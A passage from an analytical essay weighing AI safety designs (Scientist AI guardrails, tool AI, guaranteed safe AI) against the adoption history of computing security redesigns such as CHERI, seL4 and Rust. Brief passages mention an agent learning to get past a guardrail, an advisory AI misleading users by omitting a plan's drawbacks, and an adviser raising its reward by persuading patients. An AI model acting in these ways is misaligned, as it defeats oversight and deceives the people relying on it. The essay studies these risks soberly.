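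LawZero has had more success with governments and donors than with AI companies. It had US$30 million at its launch in June 2025 and more than US$35 million after a Gates Foundation grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026, a joint declaration by Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments had committed up to C$300 million.

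*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), an article on the technology news site BetaKit, reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero is a non-profit partly to protect its work from commercial pressure, so it can spend years on a design that no company has ordered, which a start-up could rarely do. Canada's AI minister also presented the investment as a way to build the country's own AI capacity, so the governments have reasons to support LawZero even if the large American developers never use its product.

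LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. No AI developer appears to have agreed publicly to use Scientist AI, as a guardrail or as a replacement for its own models. This is weak evidence about eventual demand, because there is nothing to buy yet. But LawZero's plan depends on a guardrail that works with other companies' systems, so a public agreement to test one would be encouraging.

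Relations with those companies may be difficult, because Bengio's open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) urged their employees to quit. A company could still buy a good guardrail from a critic, especially if customers or regulators asked for one, but it might hesitate to give LawZero early access to its models or detailed records of what its agents do.

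LawZero may not need the developers' agreement, though. A bank that uses Claude to handle customers' requests could put a guardrail between the agent and its payment system, because the bank controls that system. Be Giant describes the aim as giving control to the people who use and deploy AI instead of the few companies that build it. The bank would lose money if the agent made a harmful payment, so it would have a direct reason to pay for protection. However, the guardrail would check the agent's actions without making the underlying model any safer.

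## Tool AI: proposals to build tools instead of agents

LawZero is trying to train a highly capable AI that has no goals. Tool AI could be much simpler, because developers could take their existing models and stop them from acting. Since 2012, supporters have changed what they mean by a tool, and the recent proposals require much more of developers than the first one did.

### From Google Maps to a market of services

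Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to make powerful AI agents friendly to humans. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because it has no outcome to bring about.

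Karnofsky described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating, from existing data, which action would score best on some measure. A tool then explains the result to its user, including the likely effects and some good alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software. If so, a developer could build a tool with hardly any new technology, just by leaving out the instruction to act.

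Karnofsky's tool could suggest collecting more data but would mostly need permission to do it. He expected people to stop requiring permission in some cases once the tool's suggestions had proved reliable. A sensible company would do this, but it could gradually turn the tool into an agent.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected AI to grow into a large collection of such systems, each providing a limited service and some developing new services. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could. A drug company, for example, might use one service to propose molecules, a second to predict side effects and a third to look for mistakes in the other two, while its scientists chose what to test. Drexler's own example was a translation system, which might need to know a lot about history and chemistry but only turns one text into another and stops when the translation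 is done.

Some of the services Drexler proposed would be agents with stable, limited jobs. He objected to a single agent that modified itself and pursued open-ended goals, because he thought it would be harder to build and would offer customers little that the services didn't.

### The 2025 definition

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines tools by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A tool may have one or two of these properties to a high degree, but a system that matches or exceeds top human ability on all three is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Aguirre wants governments to prevent. He proposes legal limits on the computing power companies use to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited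 systems would be protected from that liability.

Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, has made a similar case to the technology industry. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports a speech in Lisbon in which he urged developers to build tools instead of AGI. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), an AI-generated summary of his talk there a year later, lists self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among his examples of tools.

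A self-driving car would not be a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because it acts without its passenger's approval of each turn. It qualifies under the newer definition because it only drives. This change makes the proposal much easier to adopt for companies that sell narrow agents, but it still rules out the most capable general agents, which the leading AI developers are competing to build.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, also requires any tool with some autonomy to come with a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee must include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, and Aguirre hopes that formal proofs will eventually supply both. A developer that tried to meet this requirement would face the problems of guaranteed safe AI, including the need for an accurate world model. Karnofsky's earlier version of tool AI demands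 less of developers, but it does not include an estimate of the probability of failure.

### The cost of keeping a person involved

The main objection to tool AI is that competition will turn tools into agents. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes this argument most fully in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, beginning with the time human involvement takes.

Suppose an AI drafts a reply to a customer in one minute and an employee spends nine minutes checking it. Making the AI ten times faster shortens the whole job from 10 minutes to 9.1, but removing the employee shortens it to one. If checking takes up a share h of the time, no improvement to the AI can make the job more than 1/h times as fast. As the AI gets faster, checking takes up a larger share of the time, so removing the employee speeds up the job by a larger factor. Gwern gives the example of a trading program that spends half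 its time waiting for a human supervisor, and so can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

The person may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where players may use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players picked among moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings before the game. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this change probably happened sooner there than it would in work whose quality is harder to judge.

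Drexler accepted part of this argument. He expected companies and armies to hand over to AI the decisions that depend on fast reactions, but to keep strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and people have time to evaluate advice. He is probably right about a company deciding where to build a factory. But a lot of office work is neither urgent nor strategic. A firm with 500 invoices to process doesn't need them done in milliseconds, but it would still prefer not to pay someone to approve each one.

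### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer knows that a plastic part fails somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees and wants to find the temperature to within a tenth of a degree. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly a thousand tests or more, but ten are enough if the engineer picks each temperature to halve the remaining range. An AI that chooses its own data can sometimes reduce the amount it needs in a similar way. It can also decide how long to work on a problem and when to look something up.

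Gwern's best example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it better than any human, because it could try positions that never came up in the human games.

Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only give answers, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also leaves out things buyers care about. The best possible agent might cost more to train than an equally good tool, and a hospital might prefer a system that can't change prescriptions over one that has learned when not to change them.

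Drexler has a good reply to the AlphaGo example. He separates developing an AI system from using it, so developers can train a system by trial and error and then sell a fixed version that does one limited job. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a simulated board, and a finished copy could simply advise a human player. The learning argument therefore shows that developers will want to train systems by letting them act, which would be a problem for Scientist AI, but it does not show that they have to sell agents. The argument is stronger for jobs that nobody can simulate well, such as negotiating with suppliers, where a system may have to learn from real attempts.

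### Six lines of code

Even if a developer sells only a tool, its customers can turn it into an agent. The following program, written in the language Python, is a simplified example:

```
notes = "Goal: make this program pass its tests.\n"
while True:
    command = ask_model(notes + "What should I run next? Say DONE if finished.")
    if command == "DONE": break
    if input("Run " + command + "? ") != "yes": break
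    notes += command + "\n" + run(command) + "\n"
```

Here `ask_model` sends a question to a language model and returns its answer, and `run` carries out a command on the computer. The program asks the model what to do, shows the user its suggestion, runs it if the user types "yes", adds the result to its notes and asks again. This is close to Karnofsky's tool, but it becomes an agent if the user deletes the fifth line.

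A loop that runs a model's suggested commands can't make up for a weak model. If a task takes 50 commands and 5% of the suggestions contain a mistake the model can't repair, the agent will finish about 8% of such tasks. If the rate falls to 0.5%, it will finish about 78%. Better suggestions can therefore make a useless agent valuable without any change to the loop. A commercial agent also needs protection against errors and attacks, and developers now train models specifically for this kind of work, but a customer can still build a simple version.

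A user has a strong incentive to delete the fifth line, because approving 200 commands a day at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes. People who approve that many soon stop reading them, as they do with CaMeL's permission requests.

In a footnote to *Engineering the future*, Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would also make the tool worse for ordinary users. A programmer who is stuck may well ask a model what to run next, and the model receives the same words whether a person or an automated loop sends them.

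His other answer is the limit on computing power. He thinks that systems made of many understandable parts, like Drexler's services, may take more engineering than one enormous neural network, but that a limit would make them the more practical choice. However, a customer could still turn a model under the limit into an autonomous, general agent by running it in a loop. If the limit were low enough, that agent would be less intelligent than the systems Aguirre fears most. His proposal would then restrict how capable agents are without stopping people from using them.

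Karnofsky and Drexler also expected some people to build agents whatever the advantages of tools. Karnofsky thought that anyone who released an agent in a race for power would also ignore safety theories, so the remedy was to use security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Drexler wrote that AGI was likely to arrive "unless actively prevented", because so many people wanted to build it. He also wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. None of the three relied on every developer choosing tools voluntarily.

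### What developers built

Developers have mostly moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. YouTube, for example, replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that AI systems were still behind in autonomy, but that major companies were putting vast resources into it and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". General agents are now among the leading developers' most important products. Investment is weaker evidence of demand than sales, because it reflects what companies expected customers to want. But sales are hard to divide between chatbots and agents when one subscription pays for both.

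Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example of tool AI, now competes with self-driving cars, which act as agents. Gwern points out that people want to arrive without having to drive, more than they want good advice about a route.

Drexler's forecast has been more accurate in one respect, because customers buy AI for limited jobs such as translation and writing code. But a single language model can do all these jobs, and much the same model can also run an agent. Drexler's safety case relied partly on separate components that people could test individually and use to check one another. A company that gets every service from one model loses much of that separation.

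### Why AlphaFold did not need to be an agent

Some of the most successful AI systems are still narrow. In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that the systems that win games, predict protein structures and drive cars have very little to do with language models, so slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall AI progress in general. Of these systems, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is closest to a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A biologist gives it a protein's amino acid sequence and it returns a predicted three-dimensional shape, but it does not order chemicals or run experiments.

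AlphaFold had several advantages that most office work lacks. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein shapes, which gave its developers training data and a way to check the answers. It also took little computing power to train. Aguirre estimates that it needed about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, so a limit on computing power would hardly have affected it.

The customer also wanted the shape itself, and removing the person would have saved little time, by the same reasoning that Gwern applies to trading. If a biologist studies a prediction for an hour and then spends three months on laboratory work, that hour is about 0.2% of the total. If robots did the laboratory work in a day, the biologist's hour would be a much larger share, and a company might want an agent to choose the next experiment.

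Tools seem to compete well where the answer is valuable in itself, people can check it, and some step other than producing it takes most of the time. Similar conditions hold for much of science and engineering, which supports Aguirre's claim that people could get most of what they want from AI without AGI, though he accepts that curing diseases would take longer. But AlphaFold's success doesn't reduce demand for agents, because it doesn't do the same work. A general agent can also use AlphaFold, so better narrow tools may make agents more valuable.

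### How much protection advice provides

Tool AI has the weakest guarantee of the three AI designs, because Karnofsky's tool relies on a person to refuse bad advice. Guaranteed safe AI would bound the probability of harm, and Scientist AI is supported by a theoretical argument that training is unlikely to produce hidden goals.

It also relies on the system having no reason to mislead that person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, doubted this. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, he argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, for example which information to look for. Karnofsky replied that this was vague and didn't explain why existing software could do powerful calculations without such goals. His reply was reasonable for Google Maps, whose programmers wrote the scoring rules, but it is less convincing for a neural network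 trained by rewarding answers that people liked, since nobody wrote down what it learned to aim for.

The explanation can also mislead even if the AI has no hidden goal. Gwern cites a warning by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out a plan's most important drawback or present the plan too favourably. A commenter on the forum post illustrated this with a joke about a program that works out how to achieve "peace on earth" and reports only "press Enter for achieving peace". The user approves the plan without knowing what it is, and two years later nothing is left but crickets.

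Drexler's remedy is to change how developers score advice. An AI medical adviser that is rewarded whenever its patients recover can increase its reward by persuading them to choose the treatment it recommends. Developers can remove this incentive by scoring only its forecasts of what each treatment would do once chosen. This resembles Scientist AI's separation of prediction from action. However, Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages people found appealing.

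Accurate advice can have large effects too. Many drivers follow the same navigation apps, and Gwern notes that people regularly accuse these apps of making local traffic worse. No driver has to follow the directions, but if thousands do, the effect is much the same as if the app were steering the cars.

### What a developer gives up

A company could adopt Karnofsky's version of tool AI almost immediately by removing its model's ability to use other software and requiring a person to carry out each suggestion. The company would not need a new training method, proof or chip. In that respect, tool AI is more like a product restriction than a new kind of hardware.

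Most of the cost of building tools instead of agents would be lost sales. Suppose a job takes an employee ten hours at $60 an hour. A tool cuts this to four hours, so the labour costs $240. An agent does the job alone and the employee spends half an hour checking the result, but one job in ten fails and the employee has to do it by hand. Labour then averages an hour and a half per job, or $90. Even with these failures, a customer would pay up to $150 more per job for the agent than for the tool.

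The tool becomes the better choice if each of the agent's failures also does more than $1,500 of damage. This is plausible for medical treatment or large payments, but less so for a draft report or a program that the customer tests before using. The customer has little reason to count damage to other people, which is why Aguirre proposes making developers liable.

An AI company that sells only tools could start selling agents within weeks if a competitor was taking its customers, whereas a chip maker that has designed its processor around capabilities can't remove them with a software update. If the AI company publishes its model for anyone to download, it can't stop others from using it to build agents.

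## How the AI designs compare with the computing redesigns

No one appears to have published a comparison of these computing and AI designs, so any patterns are only inferences from the cases. The closest work, *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), compares the protocols that connect AI agents to tools with those of the internet. It finds that secure internet protocols took a long time to spread even after they worked. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, became a standard in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default. It became widespread after a free service made the necessary certificates easy to get, browsers began warning about unencrypted sites, and the US government required it on federal sites.

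On the measures from the stack canary example, the cases compare as follows:

| Design | Guarantee | What people must rebuild | Old work they keep | Running cost | Who pays; who benefits | Cheaper rival | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 432 | Hardware checks every access and separates procedures | Everything | Almost none | Two to three times slower, even with fixes | Equipment makers; their customers | Intel's 8086 | Hardly sold |
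| System/38 | Unforgeable pointers | Everything, but IBM did it | Skills in standard business languages | No separate figure | IBM; its customers | Ordinary business computers | Became the AS/400, without capabilities in customers' programs |
| CHERI | No access outside a capability's bounds | Chip, compiler, operating system, bits of programs | Over 99.9% of code in most ports | 0 to 53% on a prototype | Chip makers; software users | Tagging, Rust | First microcontroller chips, no phones |
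| DEC's VAX kernel | Proof that the design obeys a security policy | The kernel | DEC's operating systems | Dated hardware | DEC; agencies with secrets | C2 systems | DEC cancelled it in 1990 |
| seL4 | Proof that the kernel's code meets its specification | Kernel and services around it | Linux, inside a compartment | About 10% on messages | Research funders; operators | Ordinary kernels | Runs in some critical systems |
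| Intel MPX | Bounds checks with gaps | Nothing; recompile | Nearly all code | 50 to 150% | Intel and developers; users | AddressSanitizer for testing | GCC and Linux dropped it |
| Memory tagging | Catches about 94% of random bad accesses | Chip and memory allocator | Nearly all code | 2 to 10% on better chips | Phone makers; their customers | Older mitigations | On by default in new iPhones |
| Rust | Compiler rejects most memory errors | New code only | Old C++ code | Some checks while running | Software makers, who also benefit | More C++ | Slightly more new Android code than C++ |
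| Guaranteed safe AI | Limit on the probability of harm, if the world model is right | World model, specification, verifier | The AI, behind a gatekeeper | Useful actions it blocks | Developers or operators; everyone | Testing and monitoring | Research, now mostly on secure software |
| Scientist AI | Argument that training rarely creates hidden goals | Data, training and product | Chips and raw text | Unknown | Governments and donors; everyone | Ordinary monitors | No product yet |
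| Tool AI | A person can refuse bad advice | The product's permissions | The whole model | Employees' time | Developers and customers; everyone | Agents | Strong in some narrow jobs, while leading developers sell agents |

### Strength, reuse and small first steps

A sound guarantee was not enough to win a market. DEC cancelled a kernel that its engineers expected to earn the top security grade, and phone makers have passed over CHERI while Apple ships memory tagging, which an attacker can sometimes beat by luck. But the strength of the protection still mattered. Some military sites bought Honeywell's LOCK email guard, which came from a project designed to allow a proof of security, and MPX failed partly because it missed attacks. Most buyers seem to have wanted enough protection to justify the cost, and beyond that they cared more about the cost than about further protection.

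Potential adopters of the computing redesigns usually minded losing old work most. The speaker in a CHERI talk published by InfoQ says that embedded-systems customers quickly turn away salespeople who suggest rewriting 20 years of C code. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) call wholesale replacement of existing systems "infeasible". They partly blame the slow spread of formal verification on supporters who presented proof as an alternative to testing, which required engineers to change how they worked and learn quite different skills.

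MPX and CHERI both let developers keep nearly all their code, yet Rust, which requires programmers to learn a new language, has spread much further than either. This is probably because the first small piece of Rust is useful by itself, whereas a CHERI port can stall on one missing library. Internet protocols differ in a similar way. A website that adopts HTTPS protects its own visitors at once, but DNSSEC, which authenticates the internet's directory of names, needs many organisations to act together. Bucknall and colleagues report that DNSSEC adoption is still below 10% after two decades.

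### Early leads and misplaced costs

Weaker rivals often arrived first. The 8086 was on sale three years before the 432, and stack canaries protected C programs long before CHERI existed. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how such a lead can become permanent if a technology improves as more people adopt it.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces one of Arthur's examples. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 at first, but its value rises by 3 with every ten. If everyone chose the same technology, people who came after the thirtieth adopter would be better off with B. However, each newcomer chooses A because it is worth more at the time, and this adds to A's lead.

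The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that whoever owns B can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. In Arthur's example, the cost depends heavily on when the owner starts. If nobody has adopted either technology, the owner has to pay the first adopter a subsidy of 6. The subsidy needed falls to zero after 20 adoptions, and the total is 63. If 90 people already use A, the subsidy starts at 15, takes 50 adoptions to reach zero and totals about 380, six times as much.

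Rust shows that an early lead isn't always decisive. C++ had a head start of decades, but Google could fund the switch and benefit from the shorter review time itself. Intel was also willing to invest in the 432, but it owned the rival, which made more money. Outside computing, the economist Cowan (1990) attributes the dominance of light-water nuclear reactors largely to the US Navy's early use of them in submarines, although he says engineers considered the design inferior.

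Arthur's technology B is better for the people who adopt it, but security often benefits someone other than the buyer, so buyers may refuse it even if no rival technology has a head start. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson gives the example of disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon.

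A rival's lead and buyers who don't suffer the harm are separate obstacles with different remedies. A subsidy can overcome the lead if it comes early enough, but those buyers will lose interest when the subsidy ends.

### Who could adopt a redesign, and where

A company that controls its whole product doesn't have to persuade others to change it, but it still needs its own reason to do so. IBM and Apple could each change a processor and its software together, while CHERI on phones needed Arm, an operating-system maker and thousands of app developers to move at about the same time. DEC also supplied both the computer and its operating systems, but it still gave up on its kernel. Apple controls everything it would need to put CHERI in an iPhone, and CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) lists it among the organisations making important contributions to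 CHERI, but Apple chose tagging.

Redesigns that missed the mass market often found smaller markets where products last a long time and failures are expensive. In its assessment, the Alliance says most CHERI activity is evaluation, prototypes and early pilots, and it expects the best opportunities in fields such as defence, telecoms and critical infrastructure. Because the Alliance exists to promote CHERI, its admission that commercial demand is limited is more credible than its optimism.

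DEC's kernel should have suited such a niche, since its customers guarded military secrets. But its engineers took so long to build it that those customers had begun moving to workstations. A niche therefore seems to help only if customers still need the same thing when the developers finish. Memory tagging, by contrast, was adopted outside such a niche, reaching ordinary consumers in phones that many of them replace every few years.

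Companies have also kept parts of designs they rejected as a whole. In the 1980s, governments and large computer makers backed OSI, a rival to the internet's protocols. It lost, but its format for digital certificates, X.509, still underlies internet security. Honeywell's LOCK project also survives through the firewall that used its security design. Much less of MPX remains, and Linux developers removed its code.

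Companies sometimes keep part of a design but drop the part that provided the protection. IBM kept the System/38's abstract machine, which made it easier to sell new hardware, but removed the access rights from customers' pointers. An AI company might likewise keep the proof tools from guaranteed safe AI but never put a gatekeeper around an agent.

### Guaranteed safe AI and seL4

Guaranteed safe AI most resembles seL4. Both offer proofs that depend on assumptions about the outside world, and both can leave untrusted software in place. In the HACMS tests, seL4 confined a Linux system that the attackers controlled, much as the gatekeeper confines the AI that trades the hospital's electricity. For general agents, the better comparison is A2, the draft Orange Book grade that no operating system could meet, because nobody can yet write an adequate world model of an agent's customers.

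If guaranteed safe AI follows seL4, its first paying users will run equipment that does a narrow job and is expensive when it fails. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, ARIA hopes for uses such as balancing energy grids and managing supply chains, where it estimates potential benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. These uses fit that description, but ARIA has put cybersecurity first, so work on them may have to wait for other funders.

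Engineers will also probably use formal specifications for testing before they use them for proofs, as Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend for ordinary software. If a computer can run the specification, it can check the results of any test automatically, which helps even if nobody ever completes a proof. This would give guaranteed safe AI a useful first step, as Rust had. It also fits *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where Ammann says that developers can combine guaranteed safe AI with current safety methods.

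The comparison with seL4 would look wrong if, in the next few years, a leading AI company sold a general agent with a proved limit on the harm it could do to the people it dealt with.

### Scientist AI: the 432 or memory tagging?

As a replacement for today's models, Scientist AI looks most like the 432. A developer would have to train a new network from scratch on rewritten data. That network would then compete with conventional models whose sales fund their improvement, just as personal computer sales funded improvements to the 8086 family.

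Used as a guardrail, Scientist AI is closer to memory tagging, because it would check what an existing system does and catch only some of the bad actions. The comparison slightly overstates how reliable the guardrail would be. Engineers can calculate the 94% figure for random tags, but they would have to measure how often a guardrail recognises harm, and an agent might learn to get past it.

Companies will therefore probably use Scientist AI as a guardrail well before any large developer uses it as a replacement. The first commercial version will probably start from an existing language model because that is much cheaper, even though it has weaker theoretical support. Its first customers are likely to be firms that use agents to handle money, such as banks, rather than the companies that build the agents.

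How widely the guardrail spreads may then depend on how often it raises false alarms. Microsoft's engineers wrote that security features almost never become widespread if they slow programs by more than 10%. Interruptions are not the same as slowness, but suppose customers would accept a guardrail that wrongly interrupted up to 10% of their tasks. If each task took 200 steps, the guardrail could block no more than about one in 1,900 harmless steps. A guardrail with more false alarms might still sell to companies with a lot to lose, but probably not to people who use agents for everyday work.

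Customers will also struggle to tell a good guardrail from a bad one. Anderson explains the danger with a used-car market in which half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000, so the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000. Scientist AI is especially vulnerable because outsiders can't easily check its main selling point, training that ignores consequences. Published tests against rival monitors would help, and if LawZero can't produce good ones, cheaper guardrails will probably win.

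### Tool AI and the permission prompt

Tool AI restricts what a product may do, so it most resembles the Orange Book's clearance rules, which developers made usable by exempting trusted programs. Anderson describes something similar in Windows NT, a 1990s operating system whose access controls often made no difference because most applications either ran with an administrator's powers or needed equally dangerous ones.

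*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that developers will bypass the approved way of giving agents access if an unapproved way is easier. People will probably also bypass tools that ask permission for each action. AI companies are likely to keep the prompts but let users approve whole categories of action at once, so that people individually review a falling share of their systems' actions. Companies could use their own records to check whether this share is falling.

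Non-agentic tools should stay in use longer where customers want only an answer, as with AlphaFold, or where the law requires a person to take responsibility, as when a doctor signs a prescription. The clearance rules would be the wrong comparison if customers in ordinary office work kept approving every step even though an equally reliable agent cost no more.

### Where the comparison fails

CHERI and seL4 already worked when most buyers decided against them. When Watson and colleagues suggested in 2024 that CHERI might be the fastest path to widespread memory safety, they could point to two industrial processors. Phone makers' reluctance is therefore evidence about demand. No developer has had the chance to refuse a working Scientist AI, and nobody has demonstrated either it or guaranteed safe AI at the scale of the leading models. Both could fail because they don't work well enough, in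 which case the adoption history of the computing redesigns would hardly matter.

A processor family can last for decades, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. They therefore have frequent chances to adopt a new design, but one that takes five years to develop could be as outdated by the time it is finished as DEC's kernel was.

Lock-in may instead build up in the software around the models. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting agents to tools, had more than 70,000 potential servers after about 15 months. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. In April 2026, the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software passed certain commands to the operating system without checking them. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of that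 type from starting until its developers adapted it. Anthropic replied that the protocol treats those commands as trusted, so application developers are responsible for safeguards. A safety design that works with MCP as it is will be much easier to adopt than one that requires changing it.

A few AI companies could also switch on their own, because each controls its own training and could adopt Scientist AI without asking thousands of outside programmers to repair their code. Their position is more like Apple's than Arm's, so adoption would probably be easier for them than the CHERI case suggests. They would still need a reason to switch, as DEC did, and one company's switch would not make its competitors' models safer.

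The most important difference is who suffers the harm. Many victims of a memory bug are the software maker's own customers, though strangers can be hurt too. The worst accidents that AI safety researchers fear would harm everyone, including people who never bought an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and that companies that invest heavily in safety may fall behind faster competitors.

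*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models an AI company that sells access to other firms. Those firms pay some of the costs of unsafe behaviour, so they will pay more for a safer model, and competition among those firms generally increases investment in safety. The two works are compatible if they concern different harms. The economic model applies much better to an agent that sends a bank's money to the wrong account than to a disaster whose victims have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

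Suppose an accident would cost an AI company $1 billion and everyone else $99 billion, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of the accident by one percentage point. The safeguard would save the company an average of $10 million a year, so a company that considers only its own losses won't buy it, even though it would save society as a whole an average of $1 billion a year. Making the company liable for all the damage would correct this only if it could pay, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. The case for legally requiring safeguards before an accident happens is therefore stronger for AI than it was for memory safety.

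The eight computing cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Intel made two of the designs, and tagging and Rust are in the table partly because they compete with CHERI. The patterns come from the same cases that appear to support them, so they are useful for deciding what to look for but not for estimating the probability that developers will adopt a particular design. A different selection might also look more encouraging. Virtual memory, which lets a processor keep programs out of one another's memory, was once a demanding hardware change, and nearly every phone and personal computer now has it. The results also depend on the date of the comparison. In 2010, HTTPS would have counted as a sound redesign that had found a niche in online payments.

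## Reasons the past may not repeat: cheaper engineering and outside demand

For most of the computing redesigns, old software cost too much to adapt and too few customers would pay extra for security. Both obstacles may now be changing, because AI agents can rewrite a large program in days and governments have started to set rules for connected products and advanced AI. But AI developers are competing at a faster pace than chip makers ever did.

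### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. They kept having to fix use-after-free bugs and memory leaks. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

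Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others, which saw only the new code, looked for mistakes in it. Further rounds fixed the errors that the compiler and the tests found. Bun's tests make over a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the Rust version.

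The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, with no time to fix or add anything else, so realistically the port would never have been done without AI. The port introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has fixed. Anthropic owns Bun, which gives Sumner a reason to praise the result, but people download Bun over 22 million times a month, so a bad port would have been hard to hide. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's coding agent had been running on the Rust version since June and hardly anyone had noticed.

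GitHub, the code-hosting company, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, questions headlines that credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. The old version was in TypeScript, which already prevents most memory errors, so the project is better evidence about the cost of rewriting than about demand for memory safety.

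Both companies understood their software well and had good tests for it. Microsoft has advertised for engineers to help replace its C and C++ code by 2030, with a target of a million lines per engineer per month. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines in months. Sumner's port went faster than Microsoft's target, so that speed is possible. But a bank with 30-year-old code, few tests and no original programmers would have much more trouble checking whether the new version behaved like the old one.

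### Does cheap porting help CHERI?

AI agents should be well suited to porting large programs to CHERI, though it is unclear whether anyone has used them for this. A port changes few lines, and the processor stops the program at the exact instruction that breaks a rule, so an agent would get precise feedback. Even if agents had to process every line of a phone's software at Bun's price per line, 100 million lines would cost about $31 million, which a large phone maker could easily afford.

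This weakens the British evaluators' view that updating software was too expensive, but a phone maker would still need a reason to order the chips.

Cheap rewriting also helps CHERI's rivals. One of the best arguments for CHERI was that it could protect old C and C++ code that nobody would rewrite. If AI can turn that code into Rust for 31 cents a line, a company can get most of the protection on the chips it already has, as Bun did. Some need for CHERI would remain, because Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine, and about 4% of its new Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Still, cheap rewriting probably helps Rust more than it helps CHERI.

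### Proofs for 123 libraries

Cheaper engineering may help formal verification more than it helps CHERI, because verification's main cost was expert labour. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make proofs vastly cheaper even if the models stayed unreliable, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again.

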